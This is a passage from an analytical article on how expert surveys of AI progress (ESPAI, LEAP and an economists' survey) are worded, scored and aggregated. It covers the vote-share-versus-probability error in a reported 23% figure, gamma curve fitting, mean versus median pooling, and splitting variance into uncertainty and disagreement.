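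LEAP uses squared error to score questions that ask for a single number, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is.

The institute points out that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people into extreme forecasts, because a cautious answer rarely comes first. Paying for accuracy also works poorly for distant milestones, since a prize for the best HLMI date might not be due until the 2040s or later. ESPAI simply pays respondents for their time. A scoring rule also doesn't help if people have misunderstood the question.

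### When the panel's later vote decides

No statistical office publishes the general level of AI progress. For one question of this kind, LEAP made a future vote of the panel the outcome. Panellists read descriptions of three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

- Under slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.
- Under moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs of up to five days.
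- Under rapid progress, no human freelance software engineer can outperform it, and automated researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months.

Each scenario's description also covers writing, music, robots and self-driving cars. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. In December 2030 the Forecasting Research Institute will hold the vote and compare the forecasts with the share of panellists who chose each scenario. A question about artificial general intelligence that the institute asked in spring 2026 also depends on what panellists will later agree on.

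The vote makes it possible to score a vague question. It also lets someone with unusual views report what their colleagues are likely to conclude, which was one of the institute's arguments for it. But panellists then have to forecast both the progress of AI and their peers' judgment of it. Suppose Ada gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid progress" anyway. Her best answer is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%, four points above her own probability.

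She also needs to know who will vote. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, but the shares were 22% and 24% among participants in the first three surveys. The professions on the panel mostly agree, so the mismatch probably did little harm here.

### What the 23% meant

The institute asked experts for a share of the votes, and their average answer for rapid progress was 23%. When it published the results in November 2025, it reported this figure as a probability, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A vote share and a probability can differ completely, as the example of three imaginary experts shows.

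| Expert | Belief about the vote in 2030 | Best single answer | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" | 23% | 0% |
| Ben | 23% chance that everyone chooses it, 77% that nobody does | 0.23 × 100% = 23% | 23% |
| Clara | 25% chance that 80% choose it, 75% that 4% do | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23% | 25% |

Ada is certain the panel will split 23 to 77, so she gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning. Ben expects the panel to be unanimous and gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance of winning. Both write 23%, so a panel of Adas would have the same average as a panel of Bens. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figure how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If everyone answered the question as the institute worded it, the 23% is meaningful, though hardly anyone would think to ask for it: it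 is the experts' average probability that a panellist drawn at random in December 2030 will choose "rapid".

The panellists also probably did not all answer the question as written. The scenarios run to several long paragraphs, and nothing at the end repeats what the panellists should estimate. At least one superforecaster later said he had given his own probability by mistake. Even the institute's paper paraphrased the question as whether "the average LEAP panelist" would see slow, moderate or rapid progress, and in a footnote treated the answers as probabilities. If panellists answered different questions, rewording the report cannot separate their answers.

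Two readers of the paper raised the problem publicly in November 2025. One had already objected that respondents were only choosing the best match out of three scenarios, so a vote for "rapid" does not mean that everything in its description has come true. This reader also thought that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. One of the paper's authors replied that some respondents believed the slow scenario had already arrived. People who disagree this much about what AI can already do may choose the same scenario for opposite reasons.

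The institute accepted the criticism of its wording. By early December it had changed the paper to state that the average expert expected 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It maintained that the error had no large effect on its main findings. This is fair for most of them, which are based on other questions. The error does more to weaken the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, because the paper had used the 23% as direct evidence for it.

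A safer design would ask panellists for their own probability of each scenario and, separately, for the share of the panel they expect to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute could then score the vote forecasts and report the probabilities. In its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 47% probability that the moderate scenario would be the closest match in 2030, and 14% that the rapid one would. The difference between 23% and 14% does not show a change of mind, because the 23% is a share of votes, not a probability, and came from a different panel.

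### Signs that a question is ambiguous

An organiser can find many of these faults with a small trial run, and a reader can look for them in the published questionnaire. A question probably needs rewriting if:

- people who explain it in their own words describe different events;
- two respondents with opposite beliefs could both honestly give the same number;
- the answer is a percentage that could be either a probability or a share of something;
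- answers pile up at both ends of the scale, as happened when ESPAI asked how much AI progress would have been lost with half the funding or computing gains, and Grace and colleagues suspected a misunderstanding;
- an event gets a lower probability than another event that implies it;
- the median moves a long way when the same question appears in another format or after different questions;
- some respondents have no truthful answer available, such as "never" or "none of these";
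- nobody can say who will decide the outcome, from which data and on what date.

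## Turning the answers into one probability curve

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) produces thousands of sets of three numbers, some of them years and others probabilities. To get one published curve, the analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski reran both steps on the 2023 data with different methods. The fitting method hardly affected the result, but the method of combining affected it a great deal.

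### Fitting a curve to three answers

Grace and colleagues first cleaned the answers. In 2023, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, such as 40% within ten years but 30% within twenty. The chance that something has happened by a later date cannot be lower than the chance by an earlier one, so the analysts removed these answers. Some people typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and the analysts changed it to 10 years. The analysts recorded "never" or "infinity" as 100,000,000 years. One such entry in a hundred is enough to raise the average to a million years, which probably explains the million-year average for a 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL).

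An organiser could also publish the raw answers without fitting curves to them. Adamczewski thinks this may be preferable for a single question in a single format, because it adds no assumptions. But raw answers cover only a few points, which vary between questions and surveys. In the fixed-years format, people gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for full automation of labour (FAOL). The 40 was a mistake in an early survey that AI Impacts kept for consistency. "Ten years ahead" also meant 2032 in the 2022 survey and 2033 in the next one. In addition, some people gave years and others gave probabilities, which can't be averaged together. With a complete curve for each respondent, analysts can read off any year or probability.

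ESPAI uses the gamma family of curves, which has two adjustable numbers. The scale stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape sets the ratios between the quantiles, such as how many times longer the curve takes to reach 50% than 10%.

The median answers for HLMI in 2023 were a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 50 years. A gamma curve takes four times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10% only if its shape is about 1.52. For it to reach 50% after 20 years, its scale must then be about 16.6 years. These two numbers determine the whole curve, which stands at just under 89% after 50 years and reaches 90% after a little over 52. Adjusting the curve to come closer to the 90% answer makes it miss at least one of the other two.

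In this case the miss is too small to matter. The answers of many individual respondents fit a gamma curve much less well.

### What counts as a close fit

When no curve passes through all three points, the analysts need a rule for deciding which one comes closest. Call the respondent's stated probability p and the height of the curve in the same year q. ESPAI chooses the curve with the smallest squared error, added up over the three points:

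squared error = Σ (p − q)²

Adamczewski argues that the right measure is log loss:

log loss = −Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Both are lowest when the curve passes through the points, but they can rank the same misses very differently. The table shows three misses at a single point. Log loss is above zero even for a perfect match, so the last column gives only the amount above its minimum.

| Respondent's probability | Height of the curve | Squared error | Log loss above minimum |
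|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| 90% | 99.98% | 0.010 | 0.527 |

When a fitted curve gives 99.98% where a respondent said 90%, the squared error is no larger than when it gives 60% where the respondent said 50%. But the respondent's 90% leaves a one-in-ten chance that the milestone will not have arrived, while the curve's 99.98% leaves one in 5,000. Log loss penalizes this miss about 26 times as heavily as the miss from 50% to 60%.

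In the ESPAI data, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a chance above 99.98%, which multiplied the respondent's odds by 777. Adamczewski found that in the worst fits, the gamma curve passed very close to two of the points and missed the third entirely, and the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one. He estimates that using squared error led to extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

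To improve the fits, he then replaced squared error with log loss, tried other standard families such as the Weibull, and finally used "flexible" curves that always pass through all three points. The mathematics behind the flexible curves is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves. None of this changed the combined curve much.

Adamczewski says most of the original fits were acceptable, but that he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. Much of the reason is probably that ESPAI averages probabilities, and on that scale even the 777-fold error is less than ten percentage points. If 15% of respondents had errors of ten points, all in the same direction, the average would move by 1.5 points. The HLMI curve rises by roughly one point a year around its 50% mark, so the headline date would shift by a year or two, or less if some of the errors cancelled out.

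Poor fits matter much more to anyone who wants to publish or score individual forecasts. A simple precaution is to show respondents the fitted curve and let them correct it. ESPAI's respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves fitted to their answers.

### Four rules for combining curves

Suppose that n experts each have a cumulative curve. Write F₁(t) for the probability that the first expert gives to the milestone arriving by year t, and T₁(p) for the year in which that expert's curve reaches probability p. The analyst can combine the curves in several ways:

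- The mean of probabilities takes each year and averages the experts' probabilities: F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n. ESPAI uses this rule, and the result is its pooled distribution.
- The median of probabilities takes each year and picks the middle one of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t).
- The mean of years, or quantile average, takes each probability and averages the years: T(p) = [T₁(p) + … + Tₙ(p)] / n.
- The geometric mean of odds first turns every probability into odds, o = F / (1 − F). It multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability with F = o / (1 + o).

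On a chart with years along the bottom and probabilities up the side, the mean of years combines the curves horizontally, and the other rules combine them vertically.

Here are three invented experts. Dora expects the milestone soon, Farah expects it late, and Emil is in between.

| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Emil | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Farah | 2% | 10% | 45% |
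| Mean of probabilities | 27% | 52% | 76% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 56% | 89% |

For 2035, the experts' odds are 1.5, 0.25 and about 0.0204. Their product is 0.00765, and its cube root is 0.197. Converting these combined odds to a probability gives 0.197 / 1.197, or about 16%.

The mean of years averages dates instead of probabilities. Suppose Dora's probability reaches 50% in 2033, Emil's in 2050 and Farah's in 2110. The average is 2064, whereas the mean of probabilities reaches 50% just before 2050. If Farah instead thinks the milestone will probably never arrive, and the analyst enters 100,000,000 years for her, the average jumps to more than 33 million years. The mean of probabilities avoids this problem because Farah's curve is near zero in 2050 whether she means the year 10,000 or never. That is why Grace and colleagues found that the exact number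 they entered for "never" made no difference.

Averaging the years given in the ESPAI answers produces misleadingly late forecasts. Among people who gave years for HLMI, the average answers were 41 years for a 10% chance, 1,310 years for 50% and about 457,000 years for 90%, while the medians were 5, 20 and 50 years. Adamczewski concludes that the median is the only workable way to combine this survey's answers horizontally.

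A median also gives the same curve whether it is taken over the experts' probabilities for each year or over their years for each probability. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had not written down a proof. It holds when the number of experts is odd and each expert's curve rises steadily. The median probability for 2050 is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the experts give at least 50% by 2050. These are the same experts whose 50% year is 2050 or earlier, so the median year is also 2050 or earlier. The same reasoning works for every other year and probability. With an even number of experts, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, so the two curves can differ a little, but this hardly matters with hundreds of respondents.

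The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also reports medians, taken separately for each quantile.

### Why the mean and the median diverge

In the example, the mean of probabilities starts above the median (27% against 20% in 2035) and ends below it (76% against 85% in 2100). This happens because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Adamczewski found the same pattern in every ESPAI milestone he plotted.

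Most experts give low probabilities for an early date. No answer can be below zero, so the unusual answers are nearly all high, like Dora's 60%, and they raise the mean. The reverse happens for a late date. Most answers are high and none can exceed 100%, so the unusual answers are low, like Farah's 45%, and they lower the mean. These unusual answers don't move the median, which depends only on the middle of the ranked answers. If Dora changed her 60% to 90%, the mean for 2035 would rise by ten points and the median would still be 20%.

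The combined curve therefore rises more steeply under the median than under the mean, which makes the forecast look more certain. In the example, the median rises from 20% to 85% between 2035 and 2100, while the mean rises from 27% to 76%.

The gap between the mean and the median is especially large for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability that it would arrive within 50 years was 24.7%, while the median was 10%. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves are very low and a minority are high, so the mean is far above the median. By 2200 the median is above the mean. By 2500 most curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable group is still low, which keeps the mean well below the median. The HLMI answers show the same pattern with smaller gaps.

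The mean is the probability someone would get, on average, by adopting the forecast of a randomly chosen respondent. It gives weight to the possibility that the minority is right. The median gives that possibility much less weight, which is better if the extreme answers are careless but worse if they come from people who know something the others don't.

### Odds and the problem of certainty

Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of odds because it gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities. Adamczewski gives an example with two experts. If one gives 10% and the other 1%, the mean of probabilities is 5.5%. If the second expert lowers the 1% to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%, even though that expert now considers the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

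This is sensible if the second expert has good reason to say 0.1% instead of 1%. But few people can reliably tell such small chances apart, and this rule gives an overconfident expert a lot of influence.

It also fails when somebody gives 0% or 100%. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero. If Farah had given 0% for 2035, the combined probability would be 0%, even though Dora gave 60%. The odds of 100% are infinite, so a single 100% makes the combined probability 100%. If one expert gives 0% and another gives 100%, the result is undefined.

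ESPAI respondents often give such answers. The median chance of FAOL within 10 years was 0%, so at least half of the people asked that question in the fixed-years format answered exactly 0%. For retail salesperson jobs, more than a quarter gave 100% for 2073. Many of the fitted curves also run so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. This happens more readily near 100%, because standard number formats can store a probability of one in a billion billion but round one minus that probability to exactly 100%.

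An analyst can still use the method by replacing extreme answers with less extreme ones, which statisticians call winsorising. The result then depends heavily on the cut-off. Raising Farah's 0% for 2035 to 1% gives a combined probability of 13%, raising it to 0.1% gives 7%, and raising it to 0.01% gives 3%. The survey provides no basis for choosing a cut-off, so Adamczewski doesn't use this method for a headline result.

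He did use it to examine the mean of probabilities. For both HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean is close to the geometric mean of odds after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%. He considers this extreme trimming, particularly since half of the respondents had to name years for those two probabilities.

### How wide the combined curve should be

Statisticians have studied the width of combined forecasts in fields such as weather and finance, where outcomes arrive regularly and they can check whether forecasters are well calibrated. For a well-calibrated forecaster, 10% of outcomes fall below her 10% quantile, half fall below her median, and so on.

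Averaging several well-calibrated distributions produces one that is too wide to be well calibrated. Hora (2004) and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed in special cases that averaging spoils the calibration. In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) proved this for any number of forecasters and showed that the average is always too wide, never too narrow.

Their proof uses the height of a forecaster's cumulative curve at the actual outcome. If the outcome falls on her 30% quantile, the height is 0.3. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster's heights spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The height of the averaged curve is the average of the individual heights. This average varies less than the individual heights do unless they are perfectly correlated, so its variance is below 1/12. For two forecasters whose heights have a correlation of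 0.5, it is 1/16. The averaged curve's heights therefore bunch around 0.5, which means that outcomes land in the middle of the averaged distribution more often than it implies, and its tails are too heavy.

The underlying reason is that each forecaster has information that the others lack. If they shared it, they could often agree on a narrower forecast, but averaging their curves doesn't give any of them the others' information.

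The theorem is hard to apply to AI timelines because it assumes that the experts are well calibrated, and nobody knows how well calibrated AI researchers are about HLMI. The 17-year gap between ESPAI's two answer formats shows that the answers in at least one format are inaccurate. If the experts are overconfident, their individual curves are too narrow, and the extra width from averaging brings the result closer to the truth. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this partly explains why simple averages have worked well in practice. It would therefore be rash to assume that the averaged curve is too wide.

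An analyst can correct the curve's width using earlier forecasts with known outcomes. One method narrows or widens each expert's distribution around its median by a common factor before averaging. In one set of weather forecasts, the best factors ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. For HLMI, there are no earlier outcomes from which to estimate the factor, because HLMI can arrive only once.

Averaging years also produces a narrower distribution than averaging probabilities. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, by Yu, Taylor and Meng, credits this result to Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) and illustrates it with two bell-shaped forecasts of equal width whose centres are five standard deviations apart. Applied to AI timelines, one expert's forecast could centre on 2040 and the other's on 2090, each with a standard deviation of 10 years.

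- The mean of probabilities keeps both humps and has a standard deviation of 27 years. It gives the decade from 2060 to 2070 a chance of about 2%, as each expert does.
- The mean of years is a single bell centred on 2065 with a standard deviation of 10 years. It gives the same decade a chance of about 38%.

If the experts differ only because of random errors around a common view, the single bell may well be the better forecast, but if they hold rival theories about AI, it is a confident prediction of something both camps consider very unlikely. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 show this second kind of disagreement, since they cluster at both ends of the scale.

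Even with plenty of data, neither direction of averaging is always better. Yu and colleagues tested both on forecasts of Covid deaths and found that one can do better in the tails of the distribution while the other does better in the centre. They developed a method that averages the curves along slanted lines, with an angle that changes gradually along the curve. They use past data to help choose the angles, so the method can't be used for distant AI milestones, but it could become useful for short-range questions once enough outcomes are known.

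### One survey, two sets of dates

Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses flexible curves and the median instead of the published analysis's gamma curves and mean. It also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast of when machines could do all human work, and adds a shaded band to the chart to show how much respondents disagreed.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
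| HLMI, as first published | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, as first published | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski: merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The dates come from Adamczewski's table. His 50% year for FAOL is 2110, six years earlier than the 2116 in Grace and colleagues. That difference is small compared with the other gaps in the table.

Most of the shift from 2047 on the HLMI line to 2073 on the merged line comes from merging the milestones rather than from better statistics. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the milestones separate, his methods give 50% years very similar to the original ones.

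A rough calculation separates the effects. If the two milestones have equal weight, the mean of all the merged answers is halfway between the two published curves. In 2110, HLMI is at 80% and FAOL is at 50%, so the merged mean is at 65% and doesn't reach 80% until later. Straight lines between the published points put the merged mean's 20% year at about 2037 and its 50% year just before 2080. The real curves probably bend above these lines, so the true 50% year is likely somewhat earlier and close to Adamczewski's 2073.

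Merging therefore accounts for nearly all of the shift to a later 50% date. Using the median mainly narrows the range, moving the 20% year from about 2037 to 2048 and the 80% year from some date after 2110 to 2103. His 20% to 80% range is 55 years, compared with 79 years in the published HLMI curve, even though his version includes the far more scattered FAOL answers.

Both analyses use the same answers, so the narrower range is not evidence that experts are more certain than the first analysis suggested. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose it because it conveniently gives the same curve in both directions. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, although they make very little difference, and moderate confidence in merging.

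### Whether to merge the two milestones

The case for merging HLMI and FAOL starts from the view that their definitions are close enough to be two wordings of one question. AI Impacts already combines different wordings when it gives the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats equal weight. Adamczewski points out that anyone who objects in principle to combining answers that depend on wording should also refuse to combine those formats, which would leave four headline dates for 2023.

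His other argument is about how readers use the two dates. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven reported a result for at least one of the milestones. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. The sample is small, but it suggests that publishing the two results side by side doesn't ensure that readers will cite both. Readers can also pick whichever date suits their argument.

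AI Impacts had recognised part of this problem when it first reported the 2022 results. It had analysed only the HLMI question, and the panel put HLMI 36.6 years away. It warned that this was probably lower than an overall estimate would be, because the FAOL question had produced much later dates in 2016.

There are also good reasons not to merge the answers. First, averaging isn't the obvious way to resolve a contradiction. According to a LessWrong forum post, *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, Grace originally meant "task" very broadly, so that it included whole occupations. HLMI should then arrive no earlier than FAOL, but the panel's answers put HLMI first. A date halfway between the two may be no closer to what respondents would say if they noticed the contradiction.

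Respondents may also have understood the question differently. If some took FAOL to include physical work or adoption, the merged date of 2073 mixes forecasts of different events.

A merged series would also be less stable. The 50% year for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey, but the one for FAOL moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, and then 48 years earlier in 2023. The FAOL date is noisier because fewer people answer that question, only 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The FAOL curve is also very flat. In the 2023 results it takes more than 700 years to rise from 50% to 80%, so a small change in the average probability can move the 50% year by decades.

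The merged date also depends on the weight given to each milestone. HLMI received more than twice as many answers as FAOL in 2023, so Adamczewski draws repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both milestones count equally. If every answer had counted once, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight and the merged 50% year would have been earlier. Equal weighting is a defensible choice when nobody knows which wording works better.

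AI Impacts recommended his work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and he says it plans to use his code for later surveys. But the 2024 survey results still had a gap between the two milestones, and Portfolio reports that the researchers still cannot fully explain it.

A planner who needs a single curve can reasonably use the merged one as a hedge between two readings of the question. The separate HLMI and FAOL curves are better for finding out what researchers think, because the gap between them shows how unstable the answers are. An organiser who publishes a merged curve should print both originals beside it and state the weights.

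## Showing the spread of opinion and uncertainty

Readers cannot tell from the width of a combined curve whether the experts are unsure or divided. An analyst who has every expert's distribution can use the law of total variance to split the variance of the pooled distribution into a part due to the experts' own uncertainty and a part due to disagreement between them.

### The law of total variance

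Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Suppose an analyst picks an expert at random and then draws an outcome from that expert's distribution. Over many draws, the outcomes follow the pooled distribution, and their variance is:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first term measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the second measures how much they disagree with each other. For example, two experts might have distributions with means of 10 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 10.

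1. Each expert's own variance is 10² = 100, so the average is 100.
2. The pooled mean is 20. Each expert's mean is 10 away from it, so the variance of the means is (10² + 10²) / 2 = 100.
3. The total variance is 100 + 100 = 200, and the pooled standard deviation is about 14.1.

The formula adds the two terms because, when an expert's forecast has mean m and variance v, its average squared distance from the pooled mean M is v + (m − M)². Averaging this over all the experts gives the formula.

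Disagreement between the two experts accounts for half of the variance here. If both moved to a mean of 20 and stayed as unsure as before, the variance would halve, but the standard deviation would fall by only 29%, from 14.1 to 10.

### Three ranges for one forecast

LEAP's median forecast was that generative AI will assist 18% of US working hours in 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gives three ranges around that median, which look alike but describe different things.

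| Range | Values | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | After averaging all the experts' distributions, a quarter of the probability lies below 7.3% and a quarter above 34.6% |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | A quarter of the experts have a central forecast of 9% or less, and a quarter have one of 30% or more |
| Median lower and upper quartile forecasts | 9% to 28% | The middle answer for the 25% quantile is 9%, and the middle answer for the 75% quantile is 28% |

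Only the pooled range includes both uncertainty and disagreement. It is 27 points wide, compared with 21 for the experts' medians and 19 for the quartile forecasts. If ranges combined as standard deviations do, the pooled width would be √(21² + 19²), or about 28 points. This calculation is exact only for bell-shaped curves, but it is a useful check on a published chart.

The 9% to 28% range may not match any one expert's range. Suppose three experts give ranges of 5 to 10, 10 to 40, and 20 to 25. The median lower end is 10 and the median upper end is 25, which are 15 apart, although two of the three ranges are only 5 wide. To show how unsure individual experts are, an organiser should calculate the width of each expert's range and then take the median of those widths. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to publish such widths in later work.

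For this forecast, uncertainty accounts for 53% of the pooled variance and disagreement for 47%. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, the split is 49% to 51%, so both parts are too large to leave out.

The shares also change with the forecast date. The pooled standard deviation for working hours is 5.7 points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the share due to uncertainty falls from 65% to 53%. Converted back into standard deviations, uncertainty grew from about 4.6 to 16 points and disagreement from about 3.4 to 15. Disagreement can widen this way because experts who nearly agree about the present may expect adoption to grow at very different rates.

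These splits are approximate. LEAP's experts give only their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so half of each expert's probability lies outside the range they gave. The analysts estimate how that half is distributed by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a lower and an upper limit. Variance depends heavily on outlying values, so a different family of curves could change the split. The institute warns that its results may be less reliable in the tails.

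### Splitting the variance of a milestone forecast

The same method doesn't work for dates, because the forecast of an expert who thinks HLMI may never arrive has no finite mean year, so the variance of the years is meaningless. It does work for any single year if the analyst counts the outcome as 1 when HLMI has arrived by then and 0 when it hasn't. If an expert gives a probability p of arrival by that year, the forecast has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p).

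On the earlier panel where Ada and Ben agree, both give a 50% chance by 2045. Each forecast has a variance of 0.25 and their means are equal, so all of the variance is uncertainty. On the panel where they disagree, Ada says 100% and Ben says 0%. Neither forecast has any variance, but the variance of their means is 0.25, so all of the variance is spread of opinion. The total variance is the same on both panels because it depends only on the average forecast, which is 50% on each.

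In the 2023 ESPAI survey, respondents who gave probabilities for set years put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 34.7% on average, which gives a total variance of 0.347 × 0.653, or about 0.227. According to Adamczewski, 15% of these answers were at or below 4% and 15% were at or above 75%. This suggests a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points among the answers, or a variance of 0.09. Disagreement between respondents would then make up around 40% of the total variance, which is close to LEAP's share.

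### Economists who disagree less

Disagreement is much smaller in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026. Each economist gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for several economic measures, once for their overall expectation and once assuming rapid AI progress. The table shows how much of the variance comes from disagreement between the economists, with the rest coming from each economist's own uncertainty.

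| Forecast | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 16% | 20% |
| Labour force participation | 12% | 40% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Unemployment rate | 16% | 25% |
| Median household income | 7% | 32% |

As in LEAP, the share due to disagreement is larger for dates further ahead. It is lower overall than in LEAP, probably because GDP growth has a long record that keeps central forecasts close together, while there is hardly any record of the use of generative AI at work. The middle half of the economists' central forecasts for growth in 2030 ran only from 2% to 3%. The survey displayed past data prominently, and the institute suspects that respondents may have stuck too closely to it.

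The method may also have raised the share due to uncertainty. The analysts left out between 11% and 21% of the economists' sets of answers, depending on the question and year, because the overall range was too narrow to fit what the economist had said about rapid progress. Removing these narrow ranges makes the remaining panel look less sure. The comparison with LEAP is therefore only approximate, especially as the panels, quantiles and questions also differed.

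### Why a confidence interval is different

The band around ESPAI's published curves is a 95% confidence interval for the average, which measures how much the result depends on who happened to reply. It does not show how uncertain the respondents are or how much they disagree. AI Impacts calculates the band by bootstrapping. A computer draws a random sample of the original size from the respondents, in which some people can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their curves and repeats the process many times. For each year, the band covers the middle 95% of these averages.

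A larger sample makes the band narrower, even if opinions vary as much as before. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. If answers for some year have a standard deviation of 30 points, 1,714 respondents give a standard error of 0.72 points and a band of about 1.4 points on either side. Four times as many respondents would narrow the band to about 0.7 points on either side, but the middle half of the answers would span about the same range.

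Grace and colleagues warn below their chart for high-level machine intelligence that the band being thinner for 2023 than for 2022 doesn't mean that participants' predictions had converged. The later survey had about four times as many participants, which made the band thinner. The band also does not account for non-response bias, which a larger sample does not reduce.

Adamczewski therefore leaves the bootstrap band out of his chart and shades the middle half of the individual curves. His line, which combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, reaches 20% in 2048. For that year, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. In 2103, when the line reaches 80%, the shaded area runs from 25% to 100%.

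The shaded band holds only half of the curves because a band that held 95% of them would cover almost the whole chart. This is sensible as long as readers know that half of the panel's curves lie outside the shading.

### What a spread adds

Many decisions depend more on an unlikely outcome than on the central forecast. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on a programme that will save it $10 billion if HLMI arrives by 2031 and nothing otherwise. Leaving interest aside, the programme is worthwhile if the chance of HLMI by 2031 is above 10%. The headline year of 2047 doesn't show whether it is, but the full HLMI curve from 2023 reaches 20% in 2031, which favours funding the programme. The FAOL curve does not reach 10% until 2037, so a government that considers FAOL the better question would not fund it.

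The economists' forecasts for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, include an unlikely but serious outcome that the median doesn't show. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast for 2050 is 55%, compared with about 62% today. But the pooled distribution gives about a one-in-seven chance that the rate will be below 45% in that scenario. The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, so the chance of both rapid progress and a rate below 45% is roughly 2%. Pension planners should probably take that chance seriously, because the system would lose more than a quarter of its contributors. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that, for this reason, policymakers can't plan for the median outcome alone.

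A single number can also make a divided panel look moderate. LEAP experts gave a median 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. But a quarter of them gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. They also disagreed about how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter expected more than half, and a quarter expected less than 10%.

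Quartiles can't show whether a panel has split into camps. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% have quartiles of 25% and 75%, but so do answers that cluster tightly around those two values. A histogram shows the difference because it plots how many people gave each answer. In ESPAI, a histogram revealed the two clusters of FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100.

Finally, a breakdown of the spread can help analysts decide what to investigate next. If experts disagree, their reasons are worth examining. LEAP collects written reasons with each forecast, so analysts can compare the assumptions behind high and low answers. If the experts are all equally unsure, new data is more likely to help than further discussion.

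The economists' survey also breaks down the sources of disagreement. Disagreement accounted for about 16.4% of the variance in forecasts of GDP growth in 2030. Of this, 16.1 percentage points came from economists expecting different growth under the same AI scenario, and 0.3 points came from differences in how likely they thought each scenario was. This contradicts Cunningham (2025), who concluded that people disagree mainly about the future of AI and much less about economics. If the institute's result is right, research on how quickly firms adopt AI should do more to settle the economists' differences than another forecast of AI capabilities.

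There are two reasons for caution about this result. The institute acknowledges that economists may have imagined different AI systems when they read the same scenario, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics is about AI. The result also depends on these economists expecting AI to have modest effects on growth. Their median forecast for growth in 2030 was 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so raising the chance of rapid progress by ten percentage points hardly changes the overall growth forecast. If a panel expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth, disagreement about the pace of AI would matter far more.

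### Three objections to publishing a spread

When there is room for only one sentence, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve: a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is hardly longer than a single date and makes it much harder to mistake the forecast for a prediction of one year. Some people doubt that a spread is worth showing because they expect readers to remember only one number, and the history of ESPAI's headline year supports that expectation.

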